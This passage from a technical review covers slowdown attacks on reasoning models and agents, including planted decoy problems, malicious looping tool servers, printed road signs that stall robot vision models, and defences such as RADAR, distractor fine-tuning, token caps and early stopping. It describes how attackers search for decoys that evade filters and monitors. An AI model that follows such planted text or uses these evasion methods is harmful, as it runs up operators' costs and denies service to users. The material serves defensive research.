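RADAR detects reasoning that has stopped making progress, so it might not recognise a good decoy problem. A model working through a Markov decision process makes steady progress and stops when it has the answer. Its reasoning has the pattern of useful reflection, even though it is solving the wrong problem. The main tests included no decoys of this kind, only attacks that cause repetition or endless reconsidering. Applications built on a rented closed model can't use RADAR because they have no access to the model's attention.

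The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists two other defences against runaway output. RecurrentDetector halts a model when its internal activity starts to repeat, and PD³F schedules requests and makes the model more likely to produce the token that ends its output. They have the same limitation, at least in principle, because a model given a decoy problem still ends its output normally.

### Training models to ignore planted tasks

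The distractor injection study by Zhang and colleagues includes the most thorough attempt to fix the problem in the model itself. The researchers planted distractors of various types and in various positions in prompts from Tulu 3, a public training collection. Three larger models (Qwen-3-30B Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4-reasoning) answered each prompt several times, and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each answer was correct and whether the distractor had influenced it. The researchers dropped the easy cases in which every model succeeded, and used language models and paid human annotators to select the best of the remaining data.

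This left about 5,100 good answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. It also left 1,500 pairs of one good and one bad answer for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model to favour the good answer *y*₊ over the distracted one *y*₋ by minimising

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊) ) − log( π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the good answer grows relative to the same ratio for the bad one.

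The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, before and after SFT followed by DPO. Each figure is an average over three types of distractor. The "before" figures are recomputed from the printed gains.

| Model | General knowledge | Maths | Instructions | Tool use | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.5 → 57.8 | 28.3 → 76.0 | 37.1 → 46.8 | 31.5 → 51.1 | 5.8 → 57.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7 → 60.6 | 42.8 → 89.1 | 28.3 → 33.3 | 31.1 → 46.4 | 3.1 → 32.0 |
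| Phi-4 reasoning mini | 7.2 → 55.1 | 37.5 → 79.3 | 14.4 → 18.7 | 20.4 → 23.8 | 2.4 → 15.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 30.2 → 39.0 | 77.9 → 81.7 | 16.7 → 18.9 | 19.9 → 22.6 | 5.2 → 3.2 |

Only Qwen-3-8B achieved the gain of "over 50 points" reported in the abstract, and only on general knowledge and judging. Both Qwen models and Phi-4 improved by more than 40 points on general knowledge and maths. The Llama model improved very little. The paper reports that it gained 39.9 points on following instructions, but that figure uses the sum of its scores for the three distractors (56.6%) instead of their average (18.9%). Using the average, the gain is about two points.

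Nearly all the improvement came from imitation through SFT. SFT alone raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on general knowledge by 51 points, compared with half a point for DPO alone.

The training did little harm to accuracy on clean prompts. All four models got worse at tool use, by one to four points, but no other loss was greater than two points. Response length changed much more. The next table gives the average number of tokens per response on clean prompts before and after training.

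| Model | General knowledge | Maths | Instructions | Tool use | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1,790 → 1,784 | 4,480 → 3,346 | 1,860 → 4,133 | 402 → 498 | 643 → 840 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1,095 → 1,793 | 4,356 → 3,560 | 2,781 → 4,081 | 391 → 533 | 705 → 708 |
| Phi-4 reasoning mini | 2,183 → 10,819 | 3,988 → 13,071 | 5,009 → 14,832 | 1,434 → 2,586 | 2,798 → 6,066 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 1,585 → 2,772 | 4,064 → 4,300 | 2,110 → 8,273 | 347 → 1,878 | 417 → 3,889 |

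After training, the Llama model wrote nine times as much as before when judging answers, with no change in accuracy. Phi-4 wrote five times as much on general knowledge. Such an increase would count as a successful slowdown attack if an attacker had caused it, and here it affects every request.

The smaller models may have copied their teachers' long answers. For at least some of those teachers, the researchers set a minimum of 500 tokens per response, more than the Llama model normally used for tool use or judging. Shorter examples might avoid the problem. Both Qwen models' maths answers became shorter, and their largest increase on any other task was 2.2×, so increases as large as the other two models' aren't inevitable.

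It's also unclear how far the resistance extends. The researchers tested only competition maths, programming and logic distractors placed in the middle of the prompt. The training data included all of these types, so a new kind of distractor would be a harder test. The maths distractors came from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the models had probably trained on some of the same ones unless the researchers held them back.

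Training against noise has had smaller effects. Even after training with the best method in Lee and colleagues' *Lost in the Noise*, a small Llama model scored lower on inputs with misleading text than it had originally scored on clean inputs. For problems that have no answer, Wang and colleagues suggest training models on incomplete or contradictory premises, so that they learn to decline or ask for clarification. They also suggest changing the training reward to favour short reasoning, because they suspect that current rewards encourage models to repeat the same reasoning when they are unsure. They haven't tested either idea.

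### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who can query a defended system can search for text that gets past the defense. Most of the searches described so far already keep the candidates that make the model use the most tokens. They could also discard any that a filter blocks, which would take more queries but no new method.

Few published tests let the attacker adapt to the defence. Kumar and colleagues come close with their fitted decoys, which are designed to make the model answer wrongly when a relevance filter works. In *OverServe*, Yu and colleagues kept only tool-request pairs that had passed automated reviews, so their attack had already beaten one defence before they measured it. But the distractors used to test the fine-tuned models were not rewritten to get around the training, and RADAR's main tests used attacks that were not adapted to its attention measures.

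The reported failures of these defences are therefore more reliable than the reported successes. Zhou and colleagues' server evaded the monitors more than 97% of the time without being optimised to do so, and an attacker who did optimise for evasion is unlikely to do worse. The gains from paraphrasing, RADAR and fine-tuning could shrink once an attacker searches for text that defeats them.

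## More reasoning, less reasoning and spending caps

An operator can also change how much the model reasons without changing the input. More reasoning may help the model recognise and ignore planted text. Reducing or capping reasoning limits the cost of a slowdown attack. An operator who worries about both wrong answers and high bills therefore has to make a trade-off.

### The case for more reasoning

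The best evidence that more reasoning protects models comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at several levels of reasoning effort. They only let the models reason for longer, without training them to resist the attacks.

In the main tests, the prompt contained a maths problem and a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything inside the block, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned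 for longer.

In another test, closer to padding, the researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page with the answer, but planted instructions in the page to output a particular word instead. The attack stopped working in most settings when the model did enough reasoning.

There were some exceptions:

- **Ambiguous rules.** Resistance to 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily with more reasoning. But when an attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, more reasoning didn't help.
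- **Access to the weights.** An attacker who could insert artificial embeddings without restriction soon succeeded nearly every time, although longer reasoning still helped in most of these tests.
- **Very short reasoning.** Going from very little reasoning to slightly more sometimes helped the attacker. To answer with seven times the correct result, the model has to solve the problem and then follow the attacker's instruction, which takes some reasoning too.

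Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing which of five effort levels they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between were about equal (15.6 to 16.8). When the researchers tried prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

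These results provide little information about slowdown attacks, because an attack counted as a success only if it changed the output. A model that generated 10,000 tokens on a decoy problem and then answered correctly would have counted as robust.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in open models. The study used "budget forcing", in which a program adds the word "Wait" if the model is about to stop early, and ends the reasoning and asks for a final answer when the budget runs out. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the unrelated instructions planted in its data with a budget of 100 tokens, and about 75% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to their prompt, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more room to apply that rule, so an operator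 who raises the effort level without giving such a rule may gain much less.

The same study found the opposite when it examined the reasoning instead of the answer. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, the share of runs with no trace of the attack in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. Each token adds a small risk, as each of an agent's steps does, so longer reasoning is more likely to contain something the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues were mostly concerned about leaked secrets, but the finding also matters for slowdown attacks, which do their damage in the reasoning. But a trace of the attack doesn't prove that the model obeyed it, since a model may mention an instruction in order to reject it.

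### Attacks on the amount of reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues also described two ways to attack the amount of reasoning a model does. A "Think Less" attack gets the model to reason only briefly, which makes the model vulnerable to other attacks again. It worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. Operators can watch for it by checking for unusually low reasoning token counts.

"Nerd sniping" is the reverse, in which the model gets stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. Higher effort settings made the models safer on average, but at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. The long reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing attack could produce both. In some tests, the attacking language model discovered nerd sniping by itself.

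### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Six months later, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presented tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In the simplest, the model reads a description of two items, such as an apple and an orange, and has to answer how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. The researchers put one to five distractors between the description and the question, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code.

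They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" tests, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the "natural" tests, they let the model decide, collected five responses to each question and sorted them by length. The table shows how accuracy changed as the reasoning got longer.

| Model | Distractors | Controlled | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Maths | Near 100% → 85–90% | Similar fall |
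| Claude Opus 4 | Code | Near 100% → about 80% | Smaller fall |
| OpenAI o3 | Maths | Stable | Slight fall |
| OpenAI o3 | Code | Rise | Rise with one distractor, unclear with more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | No similar fall | 70% → 30% with five distractors |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Code | No clear change | No clear change |

In a common failure, the model considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. That habit is sensible for exam questions, where most of the information usually matters.

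A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this.

o3 had a different weakness. When the researchers worded trivial counting questions to resemble famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox, it tried to apply the complicated solution it knew. Extra distractors actually *improved* its accuracy in the controlled tests, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

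Gema and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and they acknowledge that most of these tasks are artificial. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, so an irrelevant sentence is not enough to make longer reasoning harmful.

Follow-up work from 2026 is mostly discouraging for the case for more reasoning:

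- In *Lost in the Noise*, where misleading text made longer answers less accurate on every benchmark, Lee and colleagues also ran the comparison without distractors. Longer answers were then more accurate on two of the four benchmarks.
- *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models leave instructions alone when they appear in reference text. Switching reasoning on helped only models that were capable enough to filter out the noise. With reasoning off, larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones, with pass rates of 66% for the smallest and 38% for the largest.
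- *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly all the scenarios it tested. In a simulated banking task, the success rate of one kind of injection rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that reasoning makes the model better at carrying out the injected task but no better at spotting it.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that, across 19 models, agents with longer typical trajectories followed planted instructions more often (a correlation of about 0.5). Within a single model, however, the correlation between trajectory length and attack success was about zero. This counts against the idea that every additional step gives an attack another equal chance, at least for the coding and system administration tasks in the benchmark.

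### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. In OpenAI's maths tests, the model had a clear rule about which text to ignore, and more reasoning helped it apply the rule. Gema and colleagues' distractors contained no instructions, and the model had no rule for ignoring them, so it had to work out whether a probability or a line of code mattered. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to decide wrongly that an irrelevant detail matters.

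More reasoning also affects models differently. On the same code distractors, it hurt Claude Opus 4 and helped o3. All of these models are now old, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison on the current model, using text like the application's own.

It also matters whether the defender chose the extra reasoning or the input induced it. When a defender raises the effort setting, every request gets more reasoning, including those the model would otherwise have answered too hastily. When reasoning runs long at a fixed setting, the length may be a sign that the model is having difficulty. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a hypothesis that short answers come from runs that started on the right path, while long ones come from runs that started badly and struggled to recover. If so, longer answers are more likely to be wrong, but this doesn't show that stopping earlier would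 have made them right.

DeepSeek-R1's results on the maths distractors fit that explanation, since its large drop appeared only in the natural tests. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both, so the extra reasoning itself probably caused some of the harm.

Instead of longer reasoning, a defender can spend extra computing on repeated samples and rounds of verification, both of which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) includes in its definition of test-time scaling. Shortest Majority Voting, a method in *Thinking Long, but Short*, takes a vote among several answers and uses the length of their reasoning to weight it. That might help against distractors, but a defender who runs a request five times also pays for any decoy problem five times.

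### Lower effort settings

The obvious defense against a slowdown attack is to ask the model to reason less. Kumar and colleagues tested their decoy problem on o1 at its three effort settings, apparently with only five questions.

| Effort | Clean | With decoy | Added tokens | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 4,595 | 14.3× |
| Medium | 751 | 7,313 | 6,562 | 9.7× |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 9,370 | 12.6× |

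Going from high effort to low roughly halved the cost of an attacked request. But the amplification factor was highest at low effort, because the cost of clean requests fell by a larger proportion. An attacked request at low effort still used six times as many reasoning tokens as a clean one at high effort, so lowering the effort is a weak defence.

Lower reasoning effort may also make wrong answers more likely. In OpenAI's tests with human attackers, the model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest effort level. Low effort may still suit an application that reads untrusted text and answers simple questions, if it stays accurate when tested with distractors.

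If the application chooses the effort level automatically, the choice shouldn't depend on retrieved text. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attacker could manipulate that text to make the application choose a higher level.

### A cap that stops the wrong request

A token cap is stricter than an effort setting because the program running the model enforces it, but it is hard to decide where to set it. Suppose an operator caps every o1 request at 6,000 reasoning tokens. The averages below come from Kumar and colleagues' tests.

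| Request | Average reasoning tokens | With a 6,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question, clean | 751 | Finishes |
| Factual question with decoy, low effort | 4,940 | Finishes |
| Factual question with decoy, medium effort | 7,313 | Halted |
| Olympiad problem, no attack | 6,259 | Halted |
| Sudoku, no attack | 20,588 | Halted |

The cap stops the attacked request at medium effort, but it also stops a legitimate Olympiad problem 259 tokens before the end. Raising the cap to 7,000 would let the average Olympiad problem finish and stop the attacked request 313 tokens before the end. At 7,500, both would finish. Requests vary around these averages, so no single cap would separate the two groups cleanly.

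The savings are also small. With the 6,000-token cap, the attacked request still uses 80% of the extra tokens it would have used without the cap. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, that is 30 cents instead of 37. Kumar and colleagues warn that an application can end up paying for an empty response. If it automatically retries and hits the cap again, it will have used 12,000 tokens, far more than the attacked request would have used without a cap.

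An operator who runs an open model can use budget forcing to get an answer instead of an empty response. This could work well for an easy question whose answer is in the retrieved document, but less well for an Olympiad problem. If a decoy comes with an order to solve it first, the model may use up the whole budget on it before getting to the user's question.

For agents, the cap has to cover the whole session, not just each response. Zhou and colleagues tested session token caps and limits on tool calls against their malicious server. Both measures limited the worst-case cost, but the attack still succeeded on most models by using as much of the allowance as it could.

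The maximum amplification under a cap is the cap divided by the number of tokens the request normally needs. Mistral Large normally wrote 87 output tokens per query on one of Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks, so even a cap of 10,000 tokens would allow amplification by a factor of 115. A cap high enough for difficult work therefore leaves room for large amplification of easy requests.

Legitimate agent work can also look like an attack. Lee and colleagues, who built the cyclic tools in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, noticed that models sometimes entered long loops on very hard programming problems even without malicious tools, so they tested only problems that the models could solve within a reasonable budget. An operator can't choose customers' problems that way, so a tight limit would also stop some legitimate work that might eventually have succeeded.

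### Budgets set from the user's question

A separate budget for each request would avoid some of these problems. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the effort needed from trusted text only, such as the user's question. Text planted in a web page then can't raise the budget if a program outside the model enforces it.

On SQuAD's easy questions, o1 averaged about 160 reasoning tokens, and the decoy raised this to 7,440. A budget set at three times the normal usage for this type of question, or 480 tokens, would reduce the maximum amplification from 46× to 3×, whereas the general cap of 6,000 would still allow about 38×. The operator would also need a good way to finish requests that ran out of budget. Otherwise, an attacker who could no longer run up a large bill could still prevent an answer.

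Kumar and colleagues didn't test this defence. Its main weakness is that the work a question requires is often hard to estimate from the question alone. o1 needed about 1,300 reasoning tokens to identify the murderer in a story, eight times as many as for a SQuAD question, because the difficulty is in the story rather than the question. An agent asked to fix a bug may be unable to estimate the work until it has read the code. If the estimate takes the document into account, the attacker can influence it again. A budget based on the question also gives no protection when the user is the attacker.

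The closest existing method is TALE, which estimates a token budget from a question's difficulty and puts it in the prompt. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes this as a way to reduce the computation used for ordinary requests. However, the model can exceed a budget that is only stated in the prompt, and a decoy in the same prompt may lead it to do so.

### Early stopping

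An operator can stop the reasoning once it no longer seems useful, instead of setting a budget in advance. A method called Conformal Thinking, for instance, stops the reasoning when a statistical test indicates that the model is confident enough or that more reasoning is unlikely to help. Wang and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to write unanswerable maths problems, propose stopping when the reasoning has converged or is repeating itself, but they haven't tested this.

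This kind of stopping rule lets a model keep working on a hard but legitimate problem for as long as it makes progress. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RADAR, object to fixed budgets and indiscriminate cut-offs because these can discard useful reasoning. But a stopping rule, like RADAR, could mistake work on a decoy problem for useful reasoning. And if documents contradict each other, the model may never become confident enough to stop.

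The survey lists PD³F as one of the few methods designed for hostile traffic. PD³F schedules requests and ends excessive output early, which increased capacity under attack by up to 500% across six models. According to the survey, most of the other methods have not yet been shown to resist attacks such as OverThink and ExtendAttack.

Zhang and colleagues tested several methods for reducing overthinking against their Deadlock Attack, which plants an artificial embedding in the model. None of the methods prevented the attack, and the models kept reasoning until they reached the token limit. This attacker could modify the model itself, so the result is a poor guide to how well the same methods would work against an attack through text on a web page.

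Wang and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of tokens each user can use over time. That makes sense when the user is the attacker. But if a third party planted the text, the victim would use up the allowance by asking ordinary questions.

### Shorter steps don't stop loops

Some controls act as the model chooses each word. NoWait, for example, suppresses words such as "wait" that tend to start another round of reflection. Lee and colleagues tested it against their malicious cyclic tools, with six models on three benchmarks. Even with NoWait on, adding the tools multiplied total token use by 1.3 to 15.4.

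NoWait made little difference in the worst cases, such as GLM-4.7. On HumanEval's programming tasks, the model's amplification factor fell only from 14.6× to 13.4× with NoWait, and on a set of hard science questions it rose from 10.8× to 11.9×. With NoWait on, adding the malicious tools also cut GLM-4.7's accuracy on HumanEval from 43% to 5%.

NoWait can shorten each step, but the cyclic tools increase the number of steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that defences need to examine the structure of the tool calls. They didn't test stricter limits than their own very loose ones, which allowed 1,000 turns per session and a call depth of up to 20 in each turn.

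## What lost availability costs an agent deployment

A slowdown attack can use up an agent operator's money, computing capacity or time. Kumar and colleagues point out that chatbots and AI browsers usually charge users a flat fee or nothing, so the company behind the application pays for any extra reasoning a user's request triggers. If that company rents its model, it pays the model's provider for every token. The provider earns more from the extra tokens, so it has little financial reason to object unless it is short of capacity.

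An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware loses capacity rather than paying a token bill. Other users wait longer while its graphics cards work through a decoy problem.

### The average bill

An amplification factor describes an attacked request, but an operator pays for all requests. If a share *p* of requests is under attack and each of those costs *A* times the normal amount, the average cost rises by a factor of

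(1 − *p*) + *pA* = 1 + *p*(*A* − 1).

Suppose that *p* is 1%. The general decoy that raised GPT-5's reasoning 6.4× on factual questions would increase total reasoning tokens by about 5%. The malicious tool server that raised Llama-3.3-70B's output 315× would make total output about 4.1 times as large. The total doubles when *p* reaches 1/(*A* − 1). That is 18.5% of requests with the decoy and 0.32% with the tool server.

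The 6.4× figure comes from the weakest of four decoys that Kumar and colleagues compared on GPT-5. The strongest, tailored to its document and improved by a search, made the model use 15,500 reasoning tokens, 27.7 times the normal number. (The paper's table gives the baseline as 640 tokens, but the factors match the 560 reported elsewhere.) At *p* = 1%, that decoy would add 27%.

The formula assumes that attacked requests would otherwise have cost the average amount, so it overstates the damage if attacks mostly hit easy questions.

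The bigger problem is that *p* is unknown. Researchers have measured *A* many times, but they usually plant the text themselves, so their results don't show how often ordinary requests would encounter it. For a web page, *p* is the share of requests that retrieve the page, which is probably tiny for most pages. For a tool server, it is the share that use the tool. If a malicious server handled 5% of an agent's requests and made the output for each 315 times as large, total output would be almost 17 times as large.

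### What that comes to in dollars

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most everyday work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table applies those prices to a million requests, with 1% of them under attack.

| Attack | Normal request | Attacked request | Bill for a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General decoy | 4.2 cents | 10.5 cents | $42,000 → $42,600 |
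| Fitted decoy after a search | 4.2 cents | 34 cents | $42,000 → $45,000 |
| Malicious tool server | 0.5 cents | $1.64 | $5,200 → $21,500 |

The decoy token counts come from GPT-5 and the server token counts from Llama-3.3-70B, so these figures are illustrations rather than predictions for Opus 5.5. The last row covers output only.

The general decoy multiplies reasoning tokens by 6.4 but the cost of a request by only 2.5. Each question in that test came with about 7,500 tokens of retrieved text, so input makes up most of the normal cost, and the decoy adds little to the input. For applications that read a lot and write little, cost therefore rises less than the amplification factors suggest.

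With the tool server, rereading earlier output adds to the bill. If the model wrote its 81,830 tokens in six equal lists and reread them at every later step, it would process about 286,000 extra input tokens. These would cost $1.15 at the full input price, or about 45 cents with Anthropic's prompt caching. Some tools also charge for each use. Anthropic's web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches, so 40 unnecessary searches would add 40 cents before token charges.

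A cost of a dollar or two per attacked request is plausible for a real agent too. In the OpenClaw experiment, an attacked request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about a dollar, even though the models wrote far fewer numbers than the attacker wanted.

### A price comparison that needs correcting

Kumar and colleagues argue that slowdown attacks are getting more expensive for victims because prices per token are rising, but they overstate the rise. They write that Claude Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much as Claude 3.7, "$3 vs $50", where $3 is Claude 3.7's *input* price. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7's output cost $15 per million tokens, and reasoning counts as output, so the correct ratio is about 3.3.

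Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Fable 5 used about 3,900. At the models' output prices, those tokens cost 2.6 cents and 19.5 cents, so an attacked request was 7.6 times as expensive on Fable 5 as on Claude 3.7. The uncorrected $3 figure would make it 38 times as expensive.

Their other example compares GPT-3.5, at $1.50 per million output tokens, with GPT-5.5 Pro, at $270. It shows that customers can now buy much more expensive models, but not that a given class of model has become more expensive. Anthropic's prices have recently fallen. Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $20, while the output price of its Fable models dropped from $50 to $40 with version 5.2. An operator's exposure therefore depends on the model it chooses.

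### Why a little extra work can mean a long queue

Waiting times can rise much faster than costs. Imagine a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, with requests arriving at random. Let λ be the number of arrivals per second, *S* the time a request takes, and ρ = λE[*S*] the share of time the server is busy. The average wait before a request starts is

λ E[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

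This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory. The squared term means that a few very long requests add more to the average wait than their share of the work, because every request that arrives during a long one has to wait for it.

If each normal request takes 10 seconds and the server is busy 70% of the time, the average wait is 11.7 seconds. If 1% of requests then take 6.4 times as long, total work rises by 5.4%. But the mean squared service time, E[*S*²], rises by 40% and the server has less spare time, so the average wait rises by 60%, to 18.7 seconds.

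With an amplification factor of 315, the same 1% of requests would bring in almost three times as much work as the server could do, and the queue would grow until users gave up. Attacking about one request in 730 would use up all the spare capacity.

Real servers process many requests together, so a long request competes with the others for computing power and memory rather than blocking them completely.

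### Memory, energy and throughput

Much of that memory goes to the key-value (KV) cache, the model's record of what it has read and written. The cache holds two lists of numbers per layer for every token, a key and a value, so it grows throughout a conversation. If it fills up, the server has to delay new requests, or discard some entries and recompute them later.

Zhou and colleagues measured this pressure on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 graphics cards that ran 25 queries at a time. At peak, normal queries typically filled less than 1% of the KV cache, while queries attacked through their malicious tool server filled 35% to 74%. On Mistral Large, the peak rose from 0.4% to 73.9%. If memory use grew in proportion to the number of conversations, about 34 attacked conversations would fill the cache, whereas it would take thousands of ordinary ones.

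Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, it rose 561×, from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, while output tokens rose 315×. On Mistral Large, energy use rose 535× and output tokens rose 658×, so there is no fixed amount of energy per extra token.

The researchers also ran a fixed set of harmless requests on the same machine. The table shows how fast the machine processed them, in tokens per second, while each kind of ToolBench query was running.

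| Model | Beside normal queries | Beside decoys | Beside tool-server attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3,594 | 3,728 | 1,672 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 4,602 | 4,550 | 1,793 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 3,753 | 3,189 | 2,324 |
| Mistral Large | 2,898 | 2,724 | 1,716 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 3,812 | 3,711 | 2,106 |
| Seed-32B | 4,001 | 4,058 | 1,417 |

Across both benchmarks, the tool-server attack slowed the other work by 35% to 66%, averaging 50%. The effect of OverThink's decoys ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 7% speedup, averaging a 5% slowdown. Some of that variation is probably noise, since a decoy is unlikely to make a server faster.

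Query length may explain the difference better than the tool server's use of many turns, the explanation Zhou and colleagues give. When they repeated the decoy over six tool calls, the attacks had as many turns as the tool server's, but the other work slowed by at most 22%. The attacked queries ran to no more than about 15,000 tokens, compared with 57,000 or more for the tool server.

The test kept the number of simultaneous queries fixed, so no queue could build up. On a public service, users keep arriving, and halving the capacity of a machine that is normally busy 70% of the time would overload it. But every query in the attack condition was malicious, and an attack on 1% of requests would do far less damage, particularly at a large provider that can spread the load over many machines.

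### When the delay is the harm

For some systems, a correct answer that comes too late is useless. The July 2026 study *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* tested this with vision-language models acting as driving assistants. Each model had to give a one-sentence decision about a road scene. The attacker could only add readable text to the scene, such as on a sign.

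The researchers used one open model, Gemma 3, to search for effective text for the signs, then tested the four best signs on 3,000 new images with Gemma 3, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL. Every sign slowed every model, by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. On a subset of 100 images, one sign slowed Gemma 3 by a factor of 16.75, but that figure compares average times, which a few extremely slow responses can greatly increase.

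The signs also worked when printed. The researchers stood an A3 printout of one about two metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office. Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long to respond, and the other two models took about twice as long. The vehicle wasn't driving, so the experiment couldn't test whether slower decisions would cause accidents.

In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to respond to a scene with random text and 47.7 seconds with an optimised sign. A car at 50 km/h would travel 114 metres in the shorter time and about 660 metres in the longer one, so the model would be too slow to control braking safely even without an attack. The results are more relevant to slower decisions, such as a delivery robot choosing a route, where a delay of eight seconds might be acceptable but 48 might not.

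The study proposes a time limit, after which the robot would switch to a short answer or a smaller model. The first words of a response often indicated that it would be long, so a monitor might be able to step in before the limit. But generating the first 32 tokens took 2.5 to 3 seconds, and the researchers didn't test either safeguard on a robot. The smaller model may also make worse decisions, so an attacker could cause delays to make the robot switch to it.

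### Long answers to ordinary requests

An operator can have the same problem without planted text. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine kinds of plain request that lead to very long outputs, such as asking for over a thousand numbered items, the full text of an old book or a story with no end. The study ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on each of nine models and capped every output at 5,000 tokens.

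All nine models wrote more than they did for ordinary chat prompts. They reached the limit most often when asked for an explicit, extreme length or for a task that uses many tokens for little content, such as writing out thousands of numbers in words. Some models declined the task and then wrote thousands of tokens anyway.

It's debatable whether this is a failure, because a user who asks for 1,200 trivia questions should expect a long answer, and a model that starts writing them is doing what the user wants. The benchmark is more useful as a measure of how much a single user can cost an operator on a flat-fee plan. At Opus 5.5's price, 5,000 output tokens cost 10 cents, so the limit keeps the loss from one request small.

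Feiglin and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to be concise. They measured its side effects on the ordinary chat prompts, using a language model to judge whether each answer was complete. The table shows five of the nine models, all of which now have successors.

| Model | Average tokens | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
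| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

With the reminder, GPT-5 used 29% fewer tokens with no apparent loss of quality. The other models' token use fell far more, but many of their answers became incomplete. Most of these still answered part of the question, and a judge biased toward detail may have marked some short answers too harshly. Even so, an operator who added the reminder to every request would make ordinary answers worse to limit a few expensive ones.

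### What the defences cost

Other defences have the same problem, because they act on every request and most requests are harmless. If 1,000 out of 100,000 requests are under attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of normal requests would stop 900 attacks and 1,980 normal requests. More than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the attack. Stopping 900 general decoys would save about $56 at the prices above, or 2.8 cents for each legitimate request halted. The annoyance alone would almost always outweigh that saving. Stopping 900 tool-server attacks would save about $1,470, or 74 cents for each legitimate request halted. That could justify halting a trivial lookup, but not an hour of an agent's work on someone's software. An operator could reduce the damage from wrongly halted requests by asking the user whether to continue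 instead of stopping the task.

Checking requests for attacks also delays users. In Kumar and colleagues' ChatGPT demonstration, the decoy added 82 seconds to one answer. If that happened in 1% of a million requests, users would wait an extra 228 hours in total. A filter that took half a second per request would add 139 hours, so it would save time overall if it worked perfectly. If only 0.1% of requests were under attack, the filter would add about six times as much time as it saved.

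An attacker can also target the defence itself. Feiglin and colleagues cite research in which attackers caused a safeguard to raise false alarms and block harmless requests. If an operator halts any session that contains suspicious text, an attacker can easily deny service, because the text only has to look like an attack and no longer has to make the model reason for long.

### Unbounded consumption and known incidents

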